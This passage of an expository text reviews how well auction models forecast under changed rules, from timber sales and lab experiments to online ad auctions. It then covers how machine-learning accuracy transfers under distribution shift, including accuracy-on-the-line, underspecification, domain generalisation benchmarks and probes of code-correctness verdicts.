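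To test for common values, Haile and colleagues apply the inversion separately to auctions with different numbers of bidders. If values are private and unrelated to the number of bidders, the inferred valuations should have the same distribution for each number of bidders. If values are common, the inferred valuations should fall as the number of bidders rises, because the winner's curse gets worse. Comparing the bids themselves isn't enough to distinguish the two models, because strategic bidding can make bids rise or fall with more competition in either one. Athey and Haile found that a test of this kind can distinguish private from common values even when the data don't fully identify either model.

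Haile and colleagues applied their test to timber auctions run by the US Forest Service. In sales where the buyer paid for each unit of timber, they consistently found no evidence of common values. In lump-sum sales, where misjudging the amount of timber would cost the buyer more, the evidence against private values was mixed. They also developed versions of the test for cases where the number of bidders depends on the item, but these require assumptions about why people take part.

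However, the test assumes risk-neutral bidders, and risk aversion can produce the same pattern as a common value. For the risk-averse bidders with private valuations up to 0.75, applying the risk-neutral formula to their bids gives valuations of up to 1 when there are two bidders and up to 0.9 when there are three. The inferred valuations fall as the number of bidders grows, which counts as evidence of common values under the test, even though each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to her.

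Open auctions avoid this confusion, because a bidder with a private valuation keeps bidding up to it whatever her attitude to risk. The winner's valuation is never observed, but Athey and Haile show that the price alone is enough to identify the distribution of valuations, $F$, if valuations are private and each bidder's is drawn independently from $F$. With two bidders, the price is at most $p$ unless both valuations are higher, so the share of prices up to $p$ is $1 - (1 - F(p))^2$, which the analyst can solve for $F(p)$.

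The seller could therefore try the open format on a random selection of items. Without a reserve, the average price would be 0.333 if the bidders are risk-neutral and 0.25 if they have square-root utility. After 100 trials the standard error would be at most 0.024, small enough to tell these apart. But she couldn't tell whether risk-neutral bidders had private or common values, since both would give 0.333. To find out, she would have to run the trial with the reserve of 0.5, for which the forecasts are 0.417 with private values and 0.309 with common values.

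## How have auction models fared when the rules were different?

The seller in the last example had to choose between models without having held an open auction. The US Forest Service has long sold timber in both sealed and open auctions, so economists can fit a model to one format, use it to forecast bids in the other, and compare the forecasts with the actual bids.

### Timber sales in two formats

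*Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira, 2008) studied timber sales held between 1982 and 1990 in two neighbouring forests on the border of Idaho and Montana (the Northern forests), and others in California. The bidders were mills and logging companies. Forest managers usually chose the format themselves and sold larger tracts by open auction, though in one district they apparently chose it by drawing coloured marbles from a bag. To make the sales comparable, the economists dropped those whose characteristics made one format almost certain and adjusted for differences among the rest. After these adjustments, sealed bidding brought prices about 10% higher than open bidding in the Northern forests, but there was no clear difference in California.

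Identical risk-neutral bidders with private values would produce the same average revenue in both formats, as they did for our seller without a reserve. Athey and colleagues therefore needed a richer model, in which mills tend to value timber more than loggers do and a firm enters a sale only if its expected profit covers the cost of preparing a bid. In sealed sales, mills bid further below what the timber is worth to them than loggers do. This gives loggers a better chance of winning, so more of them enter. The records match this prediction, with sealed sales attracting about 10% more loggers.

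The economists estimated the model from sealed sales alone, using the inversion formula to infer valuations from bids. When they ignored differences in tract quality that were missing from their data, the formula gave implausibly high profit margins.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose everyone who visits a tract can see that its timber is good, and a bidder's only rival is equally likely to bid anything from 70 to 80. For a bid of 75, the formula gives shading of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and a valuation of 80, so the bidder's margin is 6%. An analyst who can't see the quality pools all the tracts and finds bids spread evenly from 0 to 100. For the same bid, she gets shading of $0.75/0.01 = 75$, a valuation of 150 and a margin of 50%. Her margin is too high because she mistakes differences between tracts for the bidder's uncertainty about the rival, and a bidder that uncertain would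 shade heavily.

Bids for the same timber tract were strongly correlated, which suggested that the data left out something about the tract's quality. In a model with a latent variable for this unrecorded quality, the median margin was about 10% in both regions. The economists also tested the fitted model by simulating sets of bids from it and comparing them with the real ones. They couldn't reject the model even at the 20% significance level, where a correct model would be rejected one time in five.

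That test covered only sealed bids. The next step was to forecast the open sales, first assuming that every bidder competes, and then assuming that the mills collude, so that all of them except the one willing to pay the most drop out at once. The table gives average prices in dollars per thousand board feet of timber.

| | Northern forests: model | Northern forests: actual | California: model | California: actual |
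|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed sales, used for fitting | 70.4 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 80.4 |
| Open sales, if mills compete | 67.8 | 63.3 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| Open sales, if mills collude | 44.1 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 85.1 |

For sealed sales, the competitive model's predictions were 5% too high in California and 1% too high in the Northern forests. For open sales, they were 2% too high in California and 7% too high in the Northern forests. An analyst who had seen only the sealed-sale errors would have expected the open-sale predictions to be worse in California, but they were worse in the Northern forests.

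The model predicted entry well in both regions. It forecast an average of 2.67 loggers at each Northern open sale, and the actual average was 2.75. It underestimated how often loggers would win, forecasting 54% in the Northern forests when the actual figure was 59%, and the gap was larger in California. California also looks less successful by total revenue, which gives more weight to large sales. The model overestimated average revenue per open sale by 7% in both regions.

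### Did the mills cooperate?

Athey and colleagues reject both competition and full collusion as explanations for the Northern open auction prices. The prices would fit if the mills cooperated about 18% of the time. But the economists chose 18% to reproduce the prices they had observed, so the match isn't a successful forecast, and the figure needs support from other evidence in the data.

They tested for cooperation among mills by comparing sales with different numbers of mills, since a lone mill has no other mill to cooperate with. Given the firms that took part, the competitive model predicted an average open price of \$50.5 for sales without mills and \$52.2 for sales with one, close to the actual \$49.8 and \$50.0. For sales with two or more mills, it predicted \$98.5, well above the actual \$87.5. They concluded that the whole shortfall in actual prices came from sales with several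 mills, as cooperation would produce.

The pattern is less clear when the model must also predict how many loggers take part. Its prediction for sales with one mill then rises to \$59.5, which is 19% too high. That is a larger percentage error than the 12% for sales with several mills, and cooperation between mills can't explain an error in sales with only one.

Risk aversion is another possible explanation, because ignoring it would also make the open-auction forecasts too high. Athey and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. In the cases that theorists have worked out, risk-averse firms would be less willing to enter sealed sales, but loggers were more willing. If loggers were risk-averse, open-auction prices should also have fallen short of the forecast in sales without mills, but they were close to it. This evidence doesn't exclude a mixture of causes.

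The estimated gain from choosing sealed bids depends on which explanation is right. According to the study's introduction, sealed bidding raises revenue by about 2 to 5% if the mills compete and 5 to 10% if they cooperate mildly. The detailed results imply larger gains with mild cooperation. Measured by price per unit, they are 9% in the Northern forests and 12% in California, and measured by revenue per sale, they are 14% and 19%. The California figures assume the same 18% cooperation, although prices there showed little sign of any.

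Sealed bidding raises more revenue in every version, so a manager who cared only about revenue could choose it without knowing whether the mills compete or collude. The case is weaker if they compete, because the estimated gain in the Northern forests is then about \$3,200 per sale, with a standard error of \$2,200. Almost all of that gain comes from the extra loggers that sealed bidding attracts. If the same firms took part in either format, the gain would be only \$320.

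This was easier than forecasting a real change of rules, because both formats were already in use in the same forests. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, made a similar comparison. They fitted a model to unrestricted timber sales, used it to forecast entry and prices in sales that the Forest Service reserved for small businesses, and report that it predicted both well. They estimate that excluding large firms substantially reduces revenue, whereas a subsidy for small bidders would raise it. The reserved sales don't test the subsidy estimate directly, because they don't show how large firms would bid against subsidised rivals.

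### Students whose valuations were known

The Forest Service never learns what a tract was worth to the firms that bid for it, so a model could forecast prices well even if its estimates of those valuations were wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the valuations and can compare the estimates with them. Bajari and Hortacsu used data from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin with 18 business students at the University of Houston. In each auction, each student received a valuation drawn at random between \$0 and \$30, and the winner earned their valuation minus their bid. Students wrote down one bid in case they had two rivals and another in case they had five.

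Bajari and Hortacsu estimated the valuations from the bids alone, using four models of how people behave:

- Risk-neutral bidders correctly anticipate how their rivals bid. One version of this model treats all bidders as alike, and another lets each have a different distribution of valuations.
- Risk-averse bidders also anticipate their rivals correctly, but shade less.
- Learners estimate their chance of winning from the bids they have seen so far.
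- Error-prone bidders choose among possible bids by a logit formula, so they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Economists call this quantal response.

The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions of valuations, in percentage points. For example, if a model estimates that 60% of valuations are below \$15 when the true share is 50%, the gap at that point is 10 percentage points.

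| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, all alike | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk-neutral, different | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Risk-averse | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Learning | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Quantal response | 11.8 | 10.5 |

Risk aversion appears to give the best results, but only with an assumed degree of risk aversion. When Bajari and Hortacsu tried to estimate that degree from the bids, they got unreasonable values in two of the three sessions. They then assumed square-root utility, which is in line with earlier experiments. Someone studying timber or oil auctions may have no such figure to use.

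If they had to pick one model, the two economists would favour the risk-neutral model that allows bidders to differ, which needs no outside information about risk. Its success with three bidders is odd, because the experimenters drew everyone's valuations from the same distribution. But the students did bid differently from one another, and this model allowed for that. The version that treats bidders as identical gave many estimated valuations between \$30 and \$40, which no student had. The economists say they discovered the better version "quite by accident", and they could tell it was better only because they had the true valuations to compare it with.

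The quantal response model failed because it mispredicted the bids of people who were unlikely to win. Someone with a valuation of \$1 has almost no chance of winning against five rivals, so any low bid earns her almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that she will bid anything from \$0 to \$10 about equally often, which makes a low bid weak evidence of her valuation. In the experiment, students with poor chances bid close to their valuations, and nobody bid above their valuation.

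The experiment also showed that estimates of risk aversion, supposedly a fixed trait, can change with the number of rivals. Using the true valuations, Bajari and Hortacsu calculated each student's risk aversion once from the three-bidder bids and once from the six-bidder bids. For 16 of the 18 students, the six-bidder estimate was lower. One student with a valuation of \$20 bid about \$16.50 in both cases, although the risk aversion implied by the three-bidder bids would have meant bidding about \$18 against five rivals. This is a problem for any method that measures risk aversion by comparing auctions of different sizes. A utility function in which risk aversion depends on how much money is at stake might explain the change.

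Bajari and Hortacsu warn that a model's success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another, and that their own test covers only the recovery of valuations. For example, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found that a quantal response model with risk aversion explained high bids in laboratory auctions well when they supplied the true valuations. The same kind of model fitted extremely poorly when Bajari and Hortacsu had to infer the valuations too. Classroom experiments with small stakes also don't show how companies bid for forests, though the rational models did better in a setting where one might have expected amateurs to depart from them.

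### New rules for online advertising

Websites and search engines auction their advertising space, and for years many used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. As in an open auction, a bidder does best by bidding her valuation. These markets are useful for testing auction models because the seller can change the rules and observe the results.

In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) tested new reserve prices at Yahoo. They calculated the new reserves using auction theory adapted to search advertising, applied them to a randomly selected group of auctions, and kept the old reserves in a control group. Revenue rose substantially. Because they had selected the auctions at random, they could attribute the increase to the new reserves rather than to a general change in the market.

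The result is good evidence that the theory gave useful advice. It is weaker evidence that the estimated valuations were accurate, because revenue changes slowly near the best reserve. For two risk-neutral bidders with valuations uniform on $[0,1]$, average revenue in an open auction with reserve $r$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + r^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}r^3.$$

Expected revenue is highest at $r = 0.5$, but a reserve of 0.4 still achieves 90% of the maximum gain over no reserve, and 0.6 achieves 86%. So a seller whose estimates were off by a fifth would also have reported a successful experiment.

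*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes another experiment, in which reserve prices raised a large publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. The researchers also found signs that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions (showings of an advertisement) for a campaign to reach enough people. In the standard model, an advertiser keeps bidding its valuation when a reserve shuts it out, but one that needs more impressions might raise its bids. The researchers discovered this constraint by changing the reserve, and might never have found it in past bids under a fixed reserve. They then built it into a structural model.

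A larger change came when publishers moved from second-price to first-price auctions, a shift that *First-price Auctions in Online Display Advertising* (Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi, 2019) calls "rapid and dramatic". Under the new rule, advertisers should start shading their bids. Publishers switched at different times, and *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues) compares those that had switched with those that hadn't yet.

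Immediately after a switch, the price per impression rose by 35% to 75%, roughly what one would expect if advertisers had not changed their bids. For example, with three bidders whose valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second-highest valuation averages 0.5 and the highest 0.75. If bidders keep bidding their valuations, making the winner pay their own bid instead of the second-highest raises the average price by 50%. In equilibrium, each bidder would bid a third less than their valuation, and the average price would return to 0.5. After the later switches, the increase did fade over time.

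A forecast from an equilibrium model would therefore have been badly wrong at first but more accurate later. A forecast that assumed unchanged bids, the naive mistake Lucas warned against, would have done better at first and then gone wrong. The same delay can mislead a seller testing a new format, because a short trial would have made first-price auctions look much more profitable than they turned out to be. The early gain may have faded for reasons other than gradual learning, but the comparison with publishers that hadn't switched makes a market-wide fall in prices an unlikely explanation. A later version of the study adds a method that better handles trends that began before a switch.

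### A parabola against a theory

None of these comparisons shows whether an analyst with a doubtful theory would do better to extrapolate from the data without any theory, and economists disagree about this. Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, quote James Heckman's verdict from 2000 that the record of structural models is "at best, mixed".

Mao and Xu (2020), in *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models*, tested both kinds of model on simulated auctions, where they knew the right answer. Each simulation produced 500 first-price auctions with 5 to 25 bidders, and the models had to forecast the average winning bid for up to 50 bidders. The statistical model was a quadratic function of the number of bidders, $n$. The structural model assumed rational, risk-neutral bidders with valuations uniform on $[0,1]$, which implies an average winning bid of $(n-1)/(n+1)$,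 so it had no parameters to estimate.

The test covered three kinds of bidder. The first kind behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The second were rational but mostly had low valuations. The third had uniformly distributed valuations but multiplied the rational bid by a random factor. In each cell of the table, the first number is the typical (root mean square) error for 5 to 25 bidders, and the second is the error outside that range.

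| Bidders | Parabola | Theory | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory assumes | 0.01 / 0.30 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.11 |
| Mostly low valuations | 0.01 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.12 |
| Random errors in bids | 0.02 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.21 |

The parabola always fits well inside the observed range but does badly outside it, for the same reason as the straight line did with the braking distances. When the theory is true, the average winning bid rises quickly at first as the number of bidders grows, then levels off just below 1. If every number of bidders from 5 to 25 is equally common, the best-fitting parabola follows this curve closely, peaks at 22 bidders and then falls. It predicts an average winning bid of 0.32 for 50 bidders, when the correct figure is 0.96.

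A theory with wrong assumptions can still predict better than the parabola outside the range, but it doesn't always. When the bids contain random errors, the theory's error inside the range is nearly eight times the parabola's, so any held-out test would favour the parabola. Outside the range, the theory predicts better because it still implies that extra bidders push the price up by less and less. When most valuations are low, the theory is worse both inside and outside the range. This second case somewhat understates how well structural models can do, because an analyst who used the inversion formula would have estimated the distribution of valuations from the bids instead of assuming that it was uniform.

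The last column shows a way to use both. Mao and Xu regressed the winning bids on the two models' forecasts,

$$\text{winning bid} = w_0 + w_1 \times \text{parabola} + w_2 \times \text{theory},$$

and chose the weights by cross-validation. The regression can shift and stretch the theory's curve until it matches the observed prices, while keeping its flattening shape. Outside the range, this combination beat both of its ingredients whenever the theory was wrong. A more flexible combination, built from decision trees, did slightly better still, with errors of 0.10 and 0.18 in those two cases. Another method they tried gives more weight to whichever model fits the observed data better. With two wrong models it relied almost entirely on the parabola, and its forecasts were just as bad.

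Combining models doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, as Mao and Xu acknowledge, because the weights come only from auctions with 5 to 25 bidders. Mao and Zheng, who propose a related method that pulls a statistical model towards a theory's forecasts, say it can help if the theory is wrong but still "informative" about how the data arise. In a simulation, the researcher can check this by looking at the auctions with 50 bidders, but a seller who has never had more than 25 has to judge it some other way. If her bidders mostly had low valuations, trusting this theory over the parabola would roughly double her error.

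## How well does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

In one of Mao and Xu's auction simulations, a held-out test would have favoured the parabola, although the theory gave better forecasts for unfamiliar numbers of bidders. Researchers need many models and at least two sources of data to find out how common such reversals are. In image recognition, they can train thousands of models on one collection of pictures and test them all on another.

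### Three thousand models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from random forests and nearest-neighbour matching to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out pictures from the source it was trained on, and on pictures from a different source. For instance, models trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 labelled images from 2016 to 2018. They then plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on the familiar source on one axis and its accuracy on the unfamiliar source on the other.

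Before plotting, they converted the accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out the accuracies crowded near the top of the scale. The dots then lay close to a straight line, and $R^2$ measures how close.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
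| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | A new collection made in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photos of a thousand kinds) | A new collection made in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

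Old and new methods mostly fell on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data. More training, or more data from the familiar source, moved a model along this line but not above it. On these datasets, the model with the higher familiar accuracy was nearly always better on the new pictures too, which is the best evidence that ordinary accuracy is worth pursuing even if conditions will change.

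### Why every model can still get worse

A straight line doesn't mean that accuracy holds up. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each picture is a long list of features $x$, which are normally distributed with mean $y\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, so its accuracy is

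$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

Now let the shift multiply the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also move the class means a little way in some random direction. With thousands of features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given $\theta$, so this last change hardly matters. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}),$$

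with the same slope for every classifier. Suppose the shift halves the signal and leaves the noise alone. Classifiers that scored 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% will now score 66%, 74%, 79% and 88%. The correlation is perfect and the ranking is unchanged, yet each of them has lost between 11 and 16 points. Familiar accuracy is therefore a good way to choose between models in this setting, but nobody can tell from it how well the chosen one will do. That takes the slope, and finding the slope takes labelled data from the new source.

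The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers' weights, so that the shift affects all classifiers alike. The linear relationship could fail when this assumption is false. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 pictures gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures gave 0.93. The theory suggests that $R^2$ is lower with equal noise because it hides faint patterns but barely affects strong ones, and so does more harm to the models that rely on faint ones.

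### Same score, different behaviour

One of Miller and colleagues' datasets, Camelyon17, showed no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The task is to detect tumours in patches of breast tissue, and the unfamiliar patches come from a hospital that stains and images tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

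In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found examples in medical imaging, language processing and health records, among other fields. Often the models differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They scored similarly on the usual test but differently on stress tests, which each probe one particular kind of change.

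In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out sentences. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%. A plausible cause is that sentences with the same words usually do imply one another in the training data, so a copy can do well there without learning that word order matters.

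Like the sales records of the shop that always discounted and advertised in the same weeks, training data can fit more than one explanation, and chance in training then determines which one a model learns. A second training run can therefore be informative even when it doesn't improve the score, because disagreement between two equally accurate models shows that the data don't determine which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since both runs may have learned the same shortcut.

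### When a better score goes with a worse result

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data can mean choosing one that does worse on unfamiliar data. They took ten networks trained on the tissue data with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. To get a wider range of models, they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital rose with familiar accuracy up to a point, then fell.

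Their explanation is that once a model has learnt most of what the stable features offer, it can improve its accuracy on familiar data further only by relying on spurious features, which lead to errors in the new setting. The thermometer in the shed is a similar case.

Earlier studies could easily miss this inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the downward slopes in their results became the vertical scatter of points that others had reported. Many studies also discard every model whose accuracy on familiar data falls short of the best, which removes the models that might do better on unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how often such patterns arise. One can't infer a rate from these datasets, because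 people chose them to study this kind of failure.

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after scrambling labels with a probability of 0.5. The region of the world was also a misleading clue to the right answer. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher familiar accuracy tended to have lower unfamiliar accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the networks hadn't fully memorised the noisy labels.

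To memorise a mislabelled image, a model has to identify it by features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 such features. On familiar data, the features vary independently around zero with variance 1, so they mostly cancel out, and their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of 1. Images that would otherwise score 3 are still classified correctly 99.9% of the time. But if each feature shifts by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score in the new data, the average score for these images falls by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5$, to −2, and the classifier gets 98% of them wrong.

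In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger noisy datasets always raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on unfamiliar data, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. However, their satellite experiment used far more label noise than most real datasets contain, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits, models with higher familiar accuracy still had higher unfamiliar accuracy when few labels were wrong. The drop in unfamiliar accuracy also depends on the shift changing irrelevant features in the direction opposed to the model's weights on them. If the shift changed those features in directions unrelated to the weights, most of the effects would cancel out.

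### Do the benchmarks test for spurious correlations?

By 2025 the debate had moved to the benchmarks themselves. On popular benchmarks, plain training often gives the best accuracy on unfamiliar data, which seems to suggest that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that most of these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that would make them harmful.

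Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about work by Salaudeen and Chiou's group, uses the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. With invented numbers, suppose a rule based on the animal's shape is right 80% of the time everywhere, and a rule based on the background is right for 90% of the familiar photos. If the background matches the animal in 85% of the new photos, the background rule is still more accurate, so familiar accuracy still predicts which rule does better on unfamiliar photos. The ranking changes only if the match falls below 80%. The correlation between animal and background therefore has to weaken substantially, or reverse, before a model that ignores the background scores higher on the benchmark. The group derives general conditions of this sort and shows that when they hold, "accuracy on the line", the strong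 correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy, disappears, though most leading benchmarks still show it.

This criticism is convincing against anyone who uses such a benchmark to decide whether removing spurious features helps. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues, who asked what happens under shifts that people meet in practice. Satellite images from later years are one example, and users can rely on the line if they expect similar shifts, but not if they fear a reversal. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which disrupt correlations that nobody would otherwise have thought to disrupt.

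A benchmark that shows the line overall may still contain groups of unfamiliar images on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the unfamiliar images. The arithmetic resembles that of the Berkeley admissions. Suppose 60% of the new photos have ordinary backgrounds and 40% have odd ones. Model A gets 95% of the ordinary photos right and 60% of the odd ones, while model B gets 80% and 70%. Overall, model A gets 81% right and model B gets 76%, even though B is better on the odd photos. It isn't surprising that the researchers found reversals, since they were looking for them. The size of the groups is better evidence, as is the fact that the images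 in each had something recognisable in common.

### Specialised training methods

Researchers have proposed many methods to avoid the spurious features that plain training may pick up. The methods aim at "domain generalisation", which means learning from several sources (domains) to do well on an unseen one. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared them under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, and none beat carefully tuned plain training by more than about a percentage point on average. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), their comparison covered 14 methods on seven image datasets and showed that most of the previously reported gains came from inconsistent testing.

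Newer methods do somewhat better. On PACS, a dataset in which models learn from three of four styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and must recognise objects in the fourth, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.8% for plain training. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works in every training style, gets 81.1%, and the best method gets 87.3%. The best method divides the work among several specialised subnetworks, so its architecture may explain part of its lead. On sketches, the style least like a photo, it scored slightly lower than plain training (76.7% against 77.1%).

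It isn't clear how much such results reveal about spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that only one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets, a set of coloured digits, was designed to test for them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that the standard benchmarks have become too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because those models were trained on similar pictures.

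Specialised training methods help a little when researchers add a spurious correlation to the data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over standard training only when the added correlation was extreme. In that case, models trained the standard way relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance when it was reversed. The specialised methods still did far worse than a model that ignored the correlation would have.

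Veitch and colleagues show that the right constraint on a model depends on what causes what, so we shouldn't expect one method to work best everywhere. Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and genre shouldn't influence the prediction. The rating shapes the text, so predictions should be unrelated to genre among films with the same true rating. If a model instead predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and tone shouldn't influence the prediction, the text shapes the votes. If a common cause links tone and votes, predictions should be unrelated to tone across all reviews. The two constraints generally conflict, and applying the wrong one may discard useful information without removing the unwanted influence.

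### Causal features against all features

*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, is the most direct test of causal ideas on ordinary tabular data. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome. They trained some models on only those features and others on all available features, then tested both in a domain the models hadn't seen.

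The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in the familiar domain, and they were also more accurate in the unfamiliar domain in all 16 tasks. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy between the two domains. Methods that search for causal features automatically did no better than the researchers' own selection.

Whether the shed example agrees with this depends on what changes. Setting the thermometer at random made the best rule worse than one that used only the outdoor temperature, but other changes to the same shed favour using the thermometer. In this table, "both" is the average of the two readings, and the figures are mean squared errors.

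| Change | Both | Outdoor temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The thermometer's noise variance doubles | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A heater warms the shed by 2 degrees | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| The thermometer reads 3 degrees too high | 2.75 | 1.00 |

If the thermometer gets worse, the average remains the better rule until the noise variance triples or the thermometer is off by more than 1.4 degrees. The thermometer also registers the effect of the heater, which a rule based only on recorded causes misses because nobody recorded the heater.

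Real tables probably resemble the second and third rows more often than the fourth. They rarely include all the causes of an outcome such as unemployment, and features that are effects of the outcome, or share a cause with it, carry information about the missing causes. The theoretical guarantee for causal features covers the worst possible changes to everything except the outcome's own mechanism, which is assumed to stay fixed. Nastl and Hardt's result shows that the shifts between domains in their data were not of that kind. Salaudeen and Chiou's objection to the image benchmarks therefore applies to these tasks as well, because a model gains no advantage from avoiding fragile correlations when none of them breaks badly in the test. Someone who expects ordinary differences between regions or years should still use all the features, but these 16 tasks don't show that doing so is safe when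 intervening on one of those features.

### Which mechanism changed?

The same dependence appears when engineers try to estimate a model's accuracy without waiting for outcomes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, recorded listening drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database fault may have replaced many people's activity with zeros, and they are no more likely to leave than before.

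The researchers simulated two kinds of change in the subscriber data, one in the mix of people and one only in their records. They then compared two estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses subscribers who leave or wrongly predicts that others will. Shimodaira's reweighting assumes that the mix of people has changed, so it gives more weight to inactive subscribers in the old data. Optimal transport assumes that only the records have changed, so it alters the old records to match the new ones and keeps the old outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

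| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was true and worse than doing nothing when it was false. The service's engineers can't tell from the listening data which assumption holds, but they can check the database for a fault.

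A study of computer code provides a recent case in which the kind of shift decides whether familiar scores are any guide. Language models now often judge whether a program is correct, and Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, looked for cheap ways to tell when such a verdict is right. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, write programs and then give a yes-or-no verdict on each. They compared four predictors of whether the verdict was right:

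- Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict.
- A probe is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations.
- A value probe uses only a small part of the activations, which the researchers had located by intervening. They copied that part from one case into another and looked for the part that carried the verdict with it.
- Counterfactual simulation copies the same part into 16 other cases and measures how strongly they adopt the verdict.

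These are the predictors' AUCs for gpt-oss, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The programming language changes in the first pair of columns, and the tasks change from competition puzzles to practical ones in the second.

| Predictor | Same language | New language | Puzzles | Practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Value probe | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
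| Probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
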